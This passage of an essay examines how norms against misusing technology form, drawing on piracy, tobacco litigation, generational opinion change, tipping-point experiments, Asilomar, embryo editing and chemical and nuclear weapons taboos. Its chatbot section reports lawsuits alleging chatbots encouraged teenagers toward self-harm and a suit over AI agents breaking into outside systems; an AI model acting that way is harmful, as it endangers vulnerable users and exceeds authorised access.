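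People report mixed motives. Among Europeans who had not used illegal sources, 44% said it was because they could find what they wanted legally, 40% mentioned harm to creators and 24% mentioned fear of punishment. People who did use illegal sources most often said that lower prices and a wider choice would make them stop. Abstainers may prefer to credit their conscience, but they still cited legal availability more often than harm to creators.

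Piracy remains common in Asia. A 2026 survey for the video industry found that 44% of consumers in eight Asia-Pacific markets still used pirated content (Mann 2026, *Survey*). File sharing is therefore a censored case, with a minimum lag of about 27 years if we start from Napster. The starting date is doubtful because nobody has shown the harm of piracy as clearly as doctors showed the harm of drink-driving. Ciesielska and Jemielniak cite some studies that found large box-office losses and others that cast doubt on whether piracy had caused them.

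### Cigarette makers in court

Between 1954 and 1994, smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against cigarette makers, and the companies paid no damages. The companies' lawyers argued that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. In 1988 a New Jersey jury made the first award in such a case, $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer. But the jury held her 80% responsible for her illness, and an appeals court overturned the award.

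In spring 1994, journalists and a university researcher obtained thousands of pages that a paralegal had copied from the confidential files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In a 1963 memo from those files, the company's chief lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Weeks before the leak, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

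The same year, Mississippi sued the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The companies could not rely on their usual defence that smokers had chosen to smoke, because the state was suing over its own costs. Other states followed, and Minnesota's suit forced the companies to release more than 30 million pages of documents.

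In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertising, and close their lobbying group. They raised the price of cigarettes by 45 cents a pack almost immediately. Smokers therefore paid much of the settlement, though the higher price also gave them a reason to quit.

The best evidence that exposing the companies changed behaviour comes from "truth", a national advertising campaign that the settlement paid for. From 2000 it told teenagers how tobacco companies had deceived people, whereas earlier campaigns had mostly told them that smoking was dangerous. In a 2005 evaluation, Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared parts of the country where teenagers had seen more of the advertisements with parts where they had seen fewer. Smoking among school students fell from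 25.3% to 18% between 1999 and 2002, and the researchers estimated that the campaign caused about 22% of that fall. Price rises and spreading smoke-free laws probably explain some of the rest.

Gallup polls around the time of the settlement found that most American adults still held smokers more responsible for their illnesses than they held the tobacco companies. Juries changed more, and from 1999 several ordered companies to pay smokers millions of dollars in punitive damages. Jurors who spend weeks reading company memos know far more than poll respondents, which may explain the difference. In later cases, Florida juries often found against the companies but still assigned the smoker a share of the fault, so people seem to have begun blaming the companies while still blaming smokers.

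The tobacco companies show little sign of having internalized new norms. The settlement stopped the practices it listed, but the companies moved their money elsewhere. Their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003, much of it on discounts that offset the higher prices. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public and were likely to continue.

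### Chatbot makers in court

Lawsuits over chatbots are closer to the tobacco cases than to the file-sharing suits, because the plaintiffs blame the maker and treat the user as the victim. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who also died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and seven more suits against the company followed in November.

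State governments then sued too, as they had sued the tobacco companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued in October (Tech Policy Press, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states. These suits concern harm to users, while California's November 2026 suit concerns agents that broke into outside systems.

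In its reply to the Raine family, OpenAI blamed their son's death partly on his own misuse of ChatGPT and said that the chatbot had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Tobacco companies won for decades with a similar argument, that smokers chose to smoke, but that defence is weaker when the user is a child. Tobacco plaintiffs needed a leak before they could see what the companies knew, whereas the Raines found thousands of messages on their son's phone and could quote them in their first complaint. However, only internal documents could establish what OpenAI's staff knew about the risk.

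Both companies have changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. This is weak evidence of a new norm, because a company afraid of damages would do the same. It would be better evidence if small makers of companion apps, including those outside the United States, adopted similar protections without pressure from lawsuits or regulators. That would suggest that the industry had begun to think it wrong to operate without them.

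To test for a change in public opinion, pollsters could ask the same people, before and after a major trial, whether the user, the parents or the company is responsible when a chatbot encourages self-harm. Yanovitzky's study of drunk driving suggests that a rise in concern would not be enough evidence of a new norm. A shift in blame that lasted after the coverage faded would be stronger evidence, especially if it were larger among people who had seen the company's internal documents. Such documents may never become public. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families, without disclosing the terms.

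## Generational turnover and changes of mind

A norm can spread because people change their minds, or because people who never held it die and younger people who hold it reach adulthood. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, where a cohort is everyone born around the same time. People use campaigns, laws and lawsuits to change minds. Cohort replacement happens without such effort, but it is slow.

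### How fast replacement can work

Suppose that adulthood lasts about sixty years, from 18 to the late seventies. If the population is steady, about one adult in sixty dies each year and a new adult takes their place. If nobody ever changes their mind, the share of adults who hold a norm changes each year by:

(share among new adults − share among adults who die) ÷ 60

If 30% of the older generation and 90% of new adults hold the norm, and replacing the older generation takes 60 years, the share of adults who hold it rises by one percentage point a year. Going from 30% to 70% takes 40 years. Reaching near-consensus, at 90%, takes the full 60 because the last members of the older generation have to die first.

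This example overstates the pace of change, because it assumes that new adults suddenly become much stricter than everyone before them. In practice, each year's new adults usually differ only a little from the previous year's, so the share rises more slowly at first. Under the formula, the share can rise by at most about 1.7 percentage points a year, which would happen if every new adult held the norm and nobody who died had held it.

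Norms can spread faster than generational turnover allows only if people change their minds. In Britain, the share of male drivers who found it difficult to avoid some drink-driving fell from 51% to 30% in about six years, twice as fast as turnover alone could have achieved. Among French smokers, support for smoke-free restaurants rose by 25 percentage points within a year after the ban took effect.

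Slower changes are harder to explain from the totals alone. In 1972 more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question, according to *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020). Support fell by about a point a year, or slightly more. Generational replacement could have produced most of that decline, but only if the generations disagreed very strongly.

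### Asking the same people again

The best way to see whether people change their minds is to ask the same people the same question several times. Between 2006 and 2014 the General Social Survey did this with three groups of adults, interviewing each group three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey used the answers to 183 questions to compare two accounts of opinion change. In the "active updating" account, people who change their answer have adopted a new position, which they keep until something else changes it. In the "settled dispositions" account, people have a fixed tendency, mostly formed before adulthood, and soon return to it after any temporary change.

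The two accounts make different predictions about the third interview. If people update, their second answer is the best guide to their third, and the first answer adds nothing. If they are settled, the first two answers are equally good guides. For each question, Kiley and Vaisey estimated:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and φ is the weight on the more recent of those two answers. A φ of 0.5 means opinions are settled, and a φ close to 1 means people are updating.

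One example is the question of whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes had been slips or passing moods, about half of the 257 would have given the new answer again in the third interview. 147 did, about 18 more than expected, so fewer than 1% of the whole sample seem to have changed their minds for good. Even so, this question had a higher φ (0.62) than three-quarters of the others.

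Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting changes of mind on 75 of the 183 questions. The share of people who made a lasting change in a two-year period was under 1% on most questions and never above 5%. Generational replacement changes about 3% of the adult population in the same time. Lasting changes of mind can also go in either direction and partly cancel out, so replacement will usually change public opinion more over the long run.

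The clearest exception was gay rights. Leading Democrats, including President Obama, endorsed gay marriage during those years, and some leading Republicans followed. Responses to all six questions on gay rights showed evidence that people had changed their minds. Support for legalizing marijuana also changed a great deal, but Kiley and Vaisey attribute this mainly to younger generations replacing older ones. Habits that involve other people, such as going to church or to a bar, changed more durably than private opinions, perhaps because new friends help sustain a new habit.

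On 22 questions, the amount of updating depended on age, and people under about 30 usually updated more. For some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, there was no sign of updating after 30. On eight questions, older people updated more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may not think about until it affects them. Most of the survey's questions concerned old subjects such as abortion, race and religion, on which most adults had made up their minds long before. Few people have a settled view of a new technology, so these results may understate how readily older adults form a view of it.

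The method also cannot distinguish misunderstood questions and careless answers from temporary changes of mind, so these errors push φ towards 0.5. The constant α absorbs any change that moves everyone equally, so φ would not reflect a norm that the whole population adopted at once.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, addressed the second problem with a method that can detect a change in the average answer. They applied it to the same 183 questions but analysed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 sets of answers. The settled account fitted better in 71% of these and the updating account in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. A still simpler model, in which neither individuals nor the average change, fitted 83% of the sets acceptably.

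Only three questions, about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home, pointed to updating in all three groups. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in a house until someone gets rid of it. Marijuana showed updating in at least one group, so the contrast with gay rights is less sharp than it first seemed. The second analysis used the same people and questions as the first, so it confirms the statistics but adds no new evidence.

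Four years is also a short time to look for a change in morals. NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, has published an analysis of 276 questions asked repeatedly over at least twenty years. Answers varied more with people's birth year than with the survey year, which again suggests generational replacement, though the analysis does not account for the effects of growing older.

World Values Survey data from eight countries, collected between 1981 and 2020, suggest that generational replacement accounts for more of the change in opinion on subjects that people find harder to discuss, although the effect was small. The difficulty ratings came from a separate survey, in which about 800 people from the same countries rated how hard their compatriots would find it to discuss each of 56 questions. People may hold opinions on awkward subjects more deeply, or they may hear fewer views that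 could change their own. If the same is true of technology, norms against sexual deepfakes may depend more on replacement than norms against using a phone while driving do.

### Which generation is stricter

Older people change their minds, given enough time. Newswise's *Aging makes us more liberal not more conservative* describes a 2007 study by the sociologists Nicholas Danigelis, Melissa Hardy and Stephen Cutler. They analysed answers from 46,510 Americans in 25 rounds of the General Social Survey, from 1972 to 2004. The questions covered the roles of women and black people, the civil liberties of groups such as atheists, and private matters such as the right to die. Opinion shifted among both people aged 18 to 39 and those aged 60 and over, but it shifted more among the older group, mostly towards tolerance.

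This can be reconciled with the finding that adults rarely change their minds. If 1% of people made a lasting change every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 16 points over the 32 years of the study. The sociologists also followed generations rather than individuals, and a generation can grow more tolerant without anyone changing their mind if its less tolerant members die younger. Older people had further to move because they started out much more conservative. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) notes that they were still hardly left-wing as a group, and that both age groups had become stricter about premarital sex and divorce.

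Generational replacement strengthens a norm only if young people are stricter than their elders, and weakens it if they are more lenient. With file sharing, for example, more American adults called unauthorized copying stealing in 2017 than in 2000, but those under 30 were less likely to do so than their elders. Young people entering adulthood are therefore very unlikely to have caused the rise. People must have become stricter as they got older, or the later survey's questions about films and television must have prompted stricter answers.

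Drink-driving shows the same pattern, though disapproval is much higher. In the British government's 2014 poll of 2,000 people, 7% of those aged 18 to 24 thought drink-driving was acceptable, compared with 1% of those aged 55 to 64 (Planet Radio, *Fifty Years Of Drink-Drive Adverts Hit Home*). Together, these percentages probably represent fewer than twenty people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

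People aged 55 to 64 in 2014 were in their twenties in 1979, when most young male drivers drank and drove every week. By 2014 this group almost universally considered drink-driving unacceptable, but many of its men must once have done it themselves. So Britain's norm cannot have come mainly from a strict generation replacing a lenient one. The poll cannot show whether the young will grow stricter, as their grandparents did, or whether a norm weakens a little among people who never saw the campaigns that created it.

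### Opinions that people keep to themselves

Public opinion can also seem to change quickly when few people have changed their private views. Gelfand and colleagues describe two ways a group can be mistaken about its own opinions. In pluralistic ignorance, people are wrong about what others think, as the young Saudi husbands were about other men's views on women working. In preference falsification, people misstate their own views to fit in or avoid trouble. Either way, a norm that most people privately dislike can survive for years, then collapse once enough of them learn that others dislike it too.

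An authority can change what people think others approve of, even without changing their own attitudes. Gelfand and colleagues cite evidence that US Supreme Court decisions can have this effect on Americans, though it seems to depend on people believing that the Court represents public opinion. Political change can also lead people to voice views they had kept private. In a series of experiments, Donald Trump's rise in popularity made people more willing to express xenophobic views in public, partly because they expected less stigma.

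Revealing hidden disapproval can change a norm only if most people already object to the misuse and underestimate how many others do. Montana's sober-driver campaign had such a misperception to correct, but there is little to correct about texting at the wheel, because American drivers already expect others to disapprove. Most of the early users who told pollsters that file sharing was not stealing seem to have meant it, so there was no hidden disapproval to reveal.

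### Tipping points in the laboratory

Tipping-point models are meant to explain such sudden changes. The simplest assume that each person will abandon a norm once a certain share of others have, and that this threshold varies from person to person. A few people with low thresholds go first, which persuades people with slightly higher thresholds, and so on. Change stops if too few people have switched to meet anyone else's threshold. Otherwise, a small minority can eventually bring along nearly everyone.

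Early estimates of how large a minority must be to change a social convention ranged from 10% to 40%. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, and both partners typed a name for the same photograph of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or what the other pairs had chosen, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

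The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the end. In the other five, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the ordinary participants switched, and in the group with 31% everyone did. The largest minority that failed was 21%, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference.

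Centola and colleagues stress that the one-quarter threshold should vary with the setting. In their model, it depends on how many past encounters people take into account, and a smaller minority is enough when they consider fewer. When the researchers made the simulated people biased in favour of the old name, the minority had to be only slightly larger.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a harder case, in which people's preferences gradually changed. As Andrighetto and Vriens (2022) describe the experiment in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, participants chose between blue and green and earned points when their choices matched. At first blue was worth more to everyone, so they all learned to choose it. Then green became more valuable to a growing number of participants,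 who had to decide whether to switch first and risk a mismatch. The researchers calculated that groups should tip at 35%, and their model correctly predicted for 23 of 24 groups whether tipping would occur.

In some groups, participants set the penalty for nonconformity themselves. They set it too high, which kept everyone on the worse colour. The first people to switch tended to be more willing to take risks and to dislike conformity more. Gelfand and colleagues add that groups in these experiments abandoned an old norm more efficiently when they were small and quickly saw what others were doing. Drivers who text and users of nudify apps act alone, so they lack these conditions.

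If tipping points exist outside the laboratory, norms could change well before generational turnover produces a majority. Suppose that 5% of older adults and 65% of new adults firmly object to some practice. Replacement alone would raise the share of objectors by about a point a year, to a quarter of the population after 20 years and half after 45. If a quarter were enough to tip the norm, the public rule could change 25 years before most people privately agreed with it. But the confederates in the naming game never wavered, and a quarter of the public may put no pressure on anyone if they only mildly disapprove.

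Tipping points are also difficult to identify in history. New habits often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to adopt them. The steep middle part can look like a tipping point even when the same gradual process has been at work throughout. Gelfand and colleagues call the mechanism behind real tipping points a black box, and cite theoretical work suggesting that they occur only in a fairly narrow range of conditions. Groups that feel a new norm threatens their identity may resist tipping altogether.

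### From naming faces to moral norms

The naming game is very different from a norm such as the one against drunk driving. Andrighetto and Vriens distinguish conventions, social norms and moral norms by people's reasons for following them. People follow a convention, which is what tipping models usually describe, because others do, as when they drive on the same side of the road. They follow a social norm because others do and also expect them to. They follow a moral norm, such as not harming innocent people, mostly regardless of what others do.

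Participants in the naming game did not think any name was wrong. They had no reason to prefer the old name apart from its popularity, so they benefited from switching once the new one became more popular. Misuses of technology are rarely like this. A driver who reads a message at the wheel benefits whether or not other drivers do the same, and one who stops gives something up each time. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), which models the spread of environmentally friendly habits, suggests that the same intervention can start a cascade, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on how much people must give up to adopt a habit and how much they care about fairness.

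Andrighetto and Vriens also point out that a tipping point changes people's expectations more than their beliefs. The first people to break with a norm act on their own convictions. Most of those who follow do so because they now expect others to behave differently, or to disapprove of anyone who keeps to the old norm. A tipping point can therefore establish a perceived norm quickly, but people may not follow it in private. Children who grow up under the new norm may come to believe in it, in which case generational replacement would lead to wide internalization. The laboratory experiments are much too short to test this.

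### Change from above and from below

Historical records can show how long a convention takes to change outside the laboratory. In *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018) traced 2,541 changes of spelling and wording in Spanish and English, using about five million texts from 1800 to 2008. Some came from a formal institution, the Royal Spanish Academy, which replaced "quando" with "cuando" in 1815. Others came from an informal authority, the American dictionaries that preferred "center" to "centre". A third group, including the shift from "rubbish" to "garbage" in American books, happened without any authority directing it.

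The researchers fitted one model to all three groups. In the model, some writers always use the same form, and the others either obey an authority or copy the mix of forms already in print. The chance that an uncommitted writer obeyed the authority was about 20% for the Spanish academy and 2% for the American dictionaries. Where there was no authority, it was close to zero, and change depended on a small number of writers committed to the new form.

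These estimates imply that a new spelling would cover half of its remaining distance to general use about every three years after a ruling by the academy, and about every thirty years with the dictionaries. One of the unregulated changes, a shift between two equivalent verb endings in Spanish, would need nearly 140 years to cover half the distance. Spanish writers chose the older ending about 80% of the time in 1800 and about 20% of the time two centuries later.

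The comparison suggests that people adopt a new rule much faster when an authority imposes it, at least if they have little stake in the old one. Laws on moral questions have a less consistent record. Gelfand and colleagues describe a study of several landmark changes in American law in the second half of the twentieth century, which found that in every case values moved in the opposite direction from what was intended. When some US states banned German in schools after the First World War, German immigrants there became more likely to marry one another and to give their children German names.

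Institutional measures have had mixed effects on norms. In the 1990s India reserved a third of the seats on village councils for women. People in villages that got a female leader this way reported less favourable views of women in politics, but their unconscious stereotypes weakened and parents' ambitions for their daughters rose. Support for smoke-free laws grew after the bans came in. Gelfand and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know when an institution will change norms as intended and when it will cause a backlash. They suggest that it may depend on whether people trust the institution, consider the change fair and feel that it threatens their identity. Rules against using a phone while driving should cause less backlash, because hardly anyone thinks of texting at the wheel as part of who they are, whereas Swedish file sharers had their own political party.

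## Restraint inside professions and governments: gene editing and weapons

In laboratory experiments, groups switched to a new norm more easily when they were small and their members could see what the others did. Some professions also have these traits, as do the few governments that own the most destructive weapons. A norm can form among them within a few years, before most of the public has heard of the technology.

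### Why a small group can move quickly

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson studied cattle ranchers in a rural Californian county for his book *Order Without Law* (1991). When stray animals did damage, neighbours settled the matter by local custom and mostly ignored the law, which many of them misunderstood. Ellickson argued that such norms develop in close-knit groups, whose members hear about each other's conduct and can reward or punish it.

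If guilt is one cost of an act, as Grasmick and Bursik argued, the disapproval of colleagues is another. Together they give a rough rule for when a member of a group will hold back:

gain from the act < guilt + (chance that colleagues find out × cost of their disapproval)

A scientist usually has to publish an experiment to gain anything from it, so colleagues are likely to find out. Their disapproval can harm a scientist's career, because the same people referee papers, award grants and write references. A profession also controls entry, so it can teach newcomers the norm before they have the skill to break it.

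The same rule predicts weaker restraint outside the group. An investor with private money doesn't need the good opinion of geneticists and has probably never taken their ethics training.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment when colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer.

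Scientists at a 1973 conference decided to make such worries public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the debate. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the danger. The meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. It let most work resume under two principles, summarized in *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*: researchers should plan containment into every experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk.

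The US National Institutes of Health turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. According to *Pathogen Security*, these forbade some experiments and applied to every institution that received federal money for recombinant DNA work. The guidelines also spread to institutions without federal money. This working rule came about three years after scientists' first public warning.

The scientists behind Asilomar had mixed motives. *Trust in Science*, which compares Asilomar with the later debate on gene editing, quotes Berg's later recollection of a fear that public debate would lead to crippling restrictions on molecular biology. Some colleagues objected even to voluntary caution. Francis Black of Yale warned in 1973 that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

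Restraint also required fairly little sacrifice at the time. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that nobody had yet put the techniques to practical use, so no company had to give up a product. Companies did not suffer much afterwards either. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules around Boston, which grew out of the same debate, helped the biotechnology industry operate there.

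The profession could punish those who ignored the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a professor in Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA after failing to get approval at home. He lost research grants and had to resign as chair of his department. Treating the patients abroad did not protect him, because his career was still in California.

The Biological Weapons Convention had a worse record. It took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined it but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for more than a decade afterwards. The programme's scientists did not need to publish, and their government wanted the weapons, so they had little reason to fear exposure or disapproval.

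### A norm before the first breach

CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, has made gene editing much easier since 2012. Doctors now use it to treat patients by editing cells that do not pass their DNA on to the patients' children. Heritable editing changes sperm, eggs or embryos, so the edit can pass to later generations.

Scientists objected to heritable editing before anyone was known to have tried it in a pregnancy. In March 2015 one group of researchers asked in *Nature* for a halt even to laboratory experiments on editing embryos. Another group, including Berg and his fellow Asilomar organizer David Baltimore, asked in *Science* that nobody attempt clinical use for the time being. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with clinical use until the method was safe and society broadly agreed on it. The national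 academies behind the summit could not enforce this. *International CRISPR summit ends in human genome editing slow down* (2015), a news report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, predicted that scientists would comply anyway, as they had in 1975.

On 25 November 2018 news broke that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment in an open letter the next day. Within four days, the organizers of a second summit, in Hong Kong, had called his work irresponsible and the Chinese government had ordered his team to stop. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and revealed that a third edited child had been born.

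The public never reacted nearly as quickly to drink-driving or smoking, but these scientists had spent three years agreeing on what they would condemn. The norm still did not prevent the act. Several American scientists had heard about the plan or the pregnancy beforehand, and some had privately advised against the plan, but none spoke publicly. Members of a small group may find it awkward to expose a colleague, so a breach may be harder to notice than the group's size would suggest.

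The norm is also worded more weakly than the anger of 2018 implies. Specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* in 2019 for a moratorium, which is a temporary halt, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). The 2023 summit's organizers said that nobody had yet shown the technology to be safe and that public debate was unfinished. Robin Lovell-Badge, who helped organize all three summits, now says that the technology is "getting there" (Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026)). By the test of consequence insensitivity, many scientists' objection is conditional because it depends on safety and public debate, and better tools will remove some of the safety concerns.

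### Companies return to embryo editing

In 2025 three American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, were exploring embryo editing. Two have since closed. They blamed a lack of money and internal conflict, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Professional disapproval may have made it harder to raise money, but nobody has shown that it did.

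In May 2025, three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy responded to the renewed interest by calling for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists their proposed sanctions, which include denying academic and financial rewards to researchers who break the moratorium and restricting their access to materials. In November, the three bodies asked regulators, funders and journal editors to deny such researchers legitimacy (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025)).

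Sanctions like these work best on people who want a scientific career. Cathy Tie left college to found a genetic screening company, and later co-founded Manhattan Genomics and started its successor, Origin Genomics. Cross (2026) reports in *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another* that most people in biotech had not heard of her until recently. Tie says that Origin will work only in the United States, under independent ethics review.

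Others have considered moving abroad. Preventive, for example, has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. The biologist Max Berry told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months, but the three professional bodies think the necessary safety research would take much more than a decade.

Some of the restraint that seems to come from the norm comes from law. For about ten years, Congress has attached a clause to spending bills that stops the US drug regulator from considering trials of edited embryos. The Broad Institute's licences for two of the newer editing methods forbid using them to make heritable changes. If Congress dropped the clause, we could see more clearly how much companies care about the norm itself.

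The medical market for embryo editing is tiny, because most couples at risk can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve parents who are certain to pass on the disease. Berry concluded that the only real use was enhancement, such as making children taller or more intelligent. The market for that could be far larger, but many genes influence such traits, and experts doubt that editing a few would achieve much.

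Restraint has also weakened inside the profession. In June 2026, Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported editing human embryos, not intended for pregnancy, with a gentler method called base editing. In *Scientific American*'s "Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses," Alexis Komor, a scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited such work in American universities and that Egli's team may have broken it. Any such agreement was already loose, since Egli's team had edited embryos with CRISPR in 2020, according to Zimmer (2026) in the *New York Times*.

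Egli's findings also supported waiting. The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in September, found unpredictable extra changes and embryos whose cells did not all carry the same DNA. Egli concluded that the method was unsafe for patients (Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos*).

Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for disease risks and traits such as height, will support the next stage of the research. The US government does not fund research that creates or destroys human embryos, so it has no grants to withdraw, whereas federal money made the Asilomar rules binding.

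Public support for the profession is uncertain. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, most people in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious condition present at birth. But majorities in 16 of the countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Perhaps people were judging the treatment when they answered the first question and the scientists when they answered the second.

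### Poison gas

Governments are a smaller group than geneticists, but no higher authority governs them. An international declaration of 1899 banned projectiles meant to spread poisonous gas. On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres, Belgium, and Germany argued that cylinders were not projectiles. Britain condemned the attack and used chlorine itself five months later. By the usual estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, a small share of the war's dead.

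In 1925, ten years after the gas attack at Ypres, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, and many states reserved the right to retaliate. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. Italy had ratified it before using mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

In the Second World War the main armies in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use them in battle. Fear of retaliation explains much of this, and some commanders also thought gas impractical. Moral horror is a poor explanation for Germany's restraint, since Germany was murdering enormous numbers of Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers. Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the older ban still mattered, because it marked gas as a special kind of weapon whose use always needed a justification.

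Later breaches mostly hurt people who could not retaliate with the same weapons. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 it killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in the Iraqi town of Halabja. Iraq's foreign minister admitted using them in the war and said that Iran had done so first. Many governments preferred Iraq to Iran, and Iraq faced little punishment. A stronger treaty, which also banned possession, opened for signature in 1993.

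In August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The Syrian government denied responsibility, then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes. International investigators later blamed it for further attacks. Germany, by contrast, had defended its use of gas in 1915 as lawful. A government that denies using chemical weapons knows that others condemn their use, though it may feel no guilt.

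### The nuclear taboo

In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japan. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this restraint to a norm against first use that developed alongside deterrence. Deterrence alone cannot easily explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons against enemies that had none, as in Vietnam.

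Tannenwald traced the norm against using nuclear weapons through American government records. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed, so they already felt constrained by it. During the Vietnam War officials worried about world opinion, and some thought nuclear use plainly wrong. By the Gulf War of 1991, she argues, most officials took it for granted that they would not use the weapons.

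Critics offer other explanations for the non-use of nuclear weapons. Leaders often had good conventional alternatives, and T. V. Paul describes a tradition of non-use that rests largely on concern for reputation and fear of setting a precedent. The records can't fully settle this, since an official who cites public revulsion may share it or only fear it. The evidence is stronger for a perceived norm than for an internalized one.

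Survey experiments cast doubt on whether ordinary Americans hold the norm against using nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked people to imagine that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, and to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the laboratory. Roughly a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

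In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked respondents to imagine that the United States was fighting a war Iran had started. It could either invade, losing 20,000 soldiers, or destroy an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon to force a surrender. About 56% preferred the nuclear strike when it would kill 100,000 civilians. When it would kill two million, 48% still did, and about 59% said they would approve if the president ordered it.

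Defenders of the taboo reply that leaders, not survey respondents, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of American war games and found that the officials and officers who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) ran a modified version of the Iran experiment and found that people became less willing to bomb the city when prompted to consider law or ethics. Both findings would make sense if the norm is strongest among people whose training or circumstances bring it to mind.

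The story also guaranteed that the bomb would work and offered few alternatives to using it. Support for destroying a city, like answers about military AI, may be as hollow as Gray and Schein thought some opposition to genetically modified food was. Still, the results make it hard to believe that most Americans would oppose a nuclear strike on principle, and a president who expected public outrage after one might be wrong.

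### Conscience, cost or law

A technology that nobody pursues may just be too expensive. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, therefore looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others.

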